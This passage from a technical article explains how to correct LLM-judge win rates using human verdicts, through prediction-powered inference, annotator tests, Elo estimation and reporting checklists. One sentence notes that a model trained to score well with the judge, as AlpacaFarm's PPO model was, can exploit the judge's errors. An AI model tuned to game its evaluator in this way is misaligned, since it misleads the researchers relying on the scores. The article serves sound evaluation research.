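Here $\bar{H}_n$ is A's win rate with human raters on the small set, and $\bar{J}_n$ and $\bar{J}_N$ are its win rates with the judge on the small and large sets. If A's win rate with the judge is lower on the large set than on the small one, the small set probably favored A by chance, so the formula lowers the human win rate. The judge has no influence when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 the result is the judge's win rate on the large set minus its error measured on the small set.

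Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is. The choice affects only the precision:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{w}) = \frac{\text{Var}(H) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(H,J)}{n} + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(J)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The variance is smallest when

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(H,J)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(J)}$$

Suppose the judge alone compares models A and B on 2,000 pairs and prefers A in 56% of them. On 200 further pairs, people prefer A in 50% and the judge prefers A in 57%. The judge and the people agree on 70% of these pairs, with no ties, so both chose A on 38.5%. The covariance is 0.385 − 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.10, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, so the best λ is 0.10/(1.1 × 0.245), or about 0.37.

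| Method | A's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 56.0% | 1.1 points |
| Humans alone, 200 pairs | 50.0% | 3.5 points |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 49.0% | 4.0 points |
| Corrected, λ = 0.37 | 49.6% | 3.3 points |

With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human verdicts alone, because measuring the judge's error on only 200 pairs adds more noise than the 2,000 extra verdicts remove. With the best λ, the estimate is slightly more precise than the human verdicts alone.

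A leads by more than five standard errors in the judge's uncorrected win rate. After the correction, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 56%, so the data don't show which model people prefer. More judge verdicts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only from 3.26 points to 3.23. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many human verdicts.

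### What the correction depends on

The small human-rated set must be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the large judge-rated set. Suppose the judge overrates A by 14 points on long conversations and not at all on short ones, and half of the pairs are long. Its overall error is 7 points. If the raters read only short conversations to save time, they will measure an error of zero, and the correction will leave the win rate unchanged.

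Researchers also need to finish adjusting the judge's prompt before they use these pairs. Otherwise they will fit the prompt to the sample and underestimate the judge's error outside it. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts per condition, with 15 as the minimum.

The ordinary formulas assume that researchers fix their sampling plan in advance. Someone who keeps adding human verdicts until the interval looks narrow enough needs a different method, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where earlier votes determine which models to compare next.

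Even under ideal conditions, the correction moves the win rate towards what the raters prefer, which may not be the truth. If the raters often approve wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' did, the formula will change an accurate judge's win rate to match their mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove human error as well, but researchers must know how often the raters are wrong, and the judge's mistakes must be independent of the raters', which they often aren't. It may be simpler to replace the ordinary human verdicts with experts' verdicts from blind adjudication, so that the correction targets the experts' judgment.

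*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* bases another correction on the judge's error rates. In the worked example, the judge chose A on 77% of the pairs where people preferred A and on 37% of those where they preferred B. If A's true win rate is θ, the judge should choose A at a rate of 0.77θ + 0.37(1 − θ) on average. It chose A on 56% of the large set, which gives a θ of 47.5%.

The standard error of that estimate is about 8.5 points, because the calculation divides by the difference between 0.77 and 0.37, which magnifies sampling error. But the method works even if A wins more or less often in the small set than in the large one, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Reusing error rates from an earlier experiment is still risky, because a judge's errors often depend on which models it is comparing.

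Without human verdicts or gold labels, there is usually no reference for correcting a judge's win rate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a statistical model of the judge's bias can't separate most biases from real differences in quality, so the size of the correction depends on the researchers' assumptions. Length control also has this limitation, because it estimates how strongly the judge responds to length but not how much of that response is unjustified. Position bias is an exception, because swapping the order of the answers reveals it directly.

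### How many human verdicts a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for win-or-lose verdicts on randomly sampled pairs, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ. However many verdicts the judge supplies, it can multiply the value of the human ones by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the worked example ρ² is 0.16, so the limit is about 1.2. With 2,000 judge-only pairs, the 200 human verdicts are worth about 235.

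Their main theorem concerns judges that are no more accurate than the model they grade. For a question with two possible answers, this means the judge would answer correctly no more often than the model does. For win rates, it means the judge agrees with people no more often than the model wins. Under this condition, ρ² can't exceed one half, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

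Real Arena votes can meet this condition. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used 5,360 comparisons involving an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, which won about 76% of them. An AI judge agreed with the voters 72% of the time, less often than if it had simply picked GPT-4 Turbo every time. The AI judge's verdicts may still be useful, because they vary from pair to pair, but they can at most double the value of the human votes.

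The theorem rarely applies to a comparison between two evenly matched models, because any useful judge agrees with people more than 50% of the time. The correlation, ρ, still sets a limit, and it equals twice the agreement rate minus one if people and the judge each split their verdicts evenly between the models.

| Agreement with people | Most that 100 human verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 104 |
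| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |

Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and leaving out the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. When the two models are evenly matched, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement. The best judge in Han and Kim's study matched voters about 70% of the time when it picked a winner. By this rule, a team comparing two similar models should probably spend its money on more human verdicts.

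On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of human verdicts for some models but never fully doubled it. They did slightly better on MMLU by using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers. A judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when checking an answer is much easier than writing one.

A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose people prefer A on 90% of prompts and the judge picks A on a random 90%. They agree 82% of the time and give A the same win rate, but the judge's verdicts carry no information about which prompts A wins, so they can't make the human estimate more precise.

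The DPO study shows that the best judge depends on whether the win rate will be corrected. GPT-4 with the concise prompt came closer to the human win rate, so it was the better choice for reporting uncorrected results. But correction removes the average error, and then only the judge's correlation with human verdicts matters. From the published percentages, ρ² was about 0.17 with the simple prompt and 0.11 with the concise one. Although it picked the wrong winner, the simple prompt would have been slightly better to combine with human verdicts, but a difference this small could be chance.

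### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether researchers are justified in using a judge's verdicts without correction. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers then set aside one person at a time and compare how well that person and the judge each agree with the others. For example, if two people and the judge choose B but the third person chooses A, the judge gets credit for that item when the third person is set aside.

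After doing this for every item, the researchers run a statistical test that allows for AI verdicts being cheaper. The judge passes if it does well enough against more than half of the people. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four prompting techniques, and on nine of ten datasets at least one combination passed. Needing only one combination to pass is an easier standard than choosing a single judge in advance.

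They conclude that researchers can rely on the annotations of a judge that passes the test. This conclusion is too strong for win rates, because the test measures how close the judge is to other raters, not whether its disagreements favour one model. A judge like GPT-4 with the simple prompt in the DPO study could do well on the test and still pick a different winner from the human raters.

The test also needs several people to label every item, which is too expensive for many studies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to studies in which different people label different items. The adapted test checks whether agreement among the labelers stays about as high when the judge is added, and about 100 items are often enough. Like the original, it can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with people. Passing it also means little if people hardly agree with each other.

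Any check of this kind is difficult when there is little overlap, meaning that few items have more than one human label. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), a digest with AI-written summaries, covers research on how much overlap is needed. With only 5%, researchers could make the wrong decision about whether to use a judge 25% of the time. They could also fail to identify the best of ten judges 65% of the time, compared with 90% if they picked one at random. The advice is to aim for an overlap of about 25%, unless the judge is borderline, and to spread it over the most informative groups of items. Spreading it this way could halve the number of good judges rejected by mistake, compared with choosing items at random.

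Overlap of that size reduces precision only slightly. Suppose a team can afford 200 human verdicts on two evenly matched models, and two raters agree 65% of the time. If one rater judges each of 200 pairs, the standard error of the human win rate is 3.5 points. If the team instead uses 160 pairs and has 40 of them judged twice, the standard error rises to about 3.7 points, but the team also learns how much its raters disagree.

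### Estimating a rating without new human votes

Kargi and Salinas use AI verdicts to estimate a new model's Elo rating, with a realistic margin of error, without needing human votes on that model. They use human votes on other models to learn how far off the judge's ratings usually are. They tested eight open-weight judges on battles among 55 Arena models. The judges mostly ranked the models in the right order, with Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average. The judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low, much like the decisive judges that Gera and colleagues described.

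Kargi and Salinas blame the practice of turning every verdict into a plain win, loss or tie. Their judges scored both answers on six criteria, so an 8 against a 2 counted the same as a 9 against an 8. They instead convert the average difference in scores, *s*, into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

The constant β controls how much confidence to place in a given difference. If β were 0.5, a six-point difference would count as a 95% chance of winning and a one-point difference as 62%. Using such probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model reduced the average error to 17.9 Elo points, equivalent to estimating a 52.6% win rate for an even contest.

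The margin of error is set by dividing each known model's rating error by its standard error and sorting the ratios. With 54 known models, the 50th smallest ratio gives a 90% interval. If that ratio is 4 and the new model's standard error is 10 points, the interval is its estimated rating plus or minus 40. Intervals based on plain wins and losses were typically 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. An interval of 132 points centred on an even contest would still include win rates from 41% to 59%. Using fractional verdicts instead made the intervals much narrower.

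This works only if the judge misjudges the new model in roughly the way it misjudged the others, and the 90% coverage holds on average across new models, not for each one. A model trained to score well with the judge, as AlpacaFarm's PPO model was, could easily fall outside its interval, because the judge's errors on ordinary models don't show how badly it will misjudge such a model. For preference tuning, human verdicts on the tuned model itself are safer.

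### What a paper should report

Readers can check a disagreement only if they have enough information to repeat the calculations. Han and Kim set a good example by releasing all their verdicts, their analysis code and a record of every departure from their registered plan. They also asked the judges to repeat some comparisons twice more, and found that GPT-6 Luna gave the same result all three times on only 81% of them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) and Arawjo both provide reporting checklists. For an alignment experiment with human and AI verdicts, a paper should report at least:

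- The human and AI win rates on the same pairs, the number of pairs, and any corrected estimate with its margin of error.
- How many ties each side called, how the win rate counts them, and how many verdicts are missing because the judge refused or gave an unreadable answer.
- How often the judge agreed with people and people agreed with each other, along with the four cells of human and AI verdicts, from which readers can calculate kappa, the paired test and the best λ.
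- Who the raters were, how many judged each pair, what instructions and time they had, and whether the researchers excluded anyone.
- The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, how often swapping the answers changed its verdict, and whether the researchers chose the prompt on separate data.
- The average length of each model's answers, and the win rate both with and without any length correction.
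- Any shared origin of the judge and the training data, including whether the judge or a related model wrote the training answers or chose between them.
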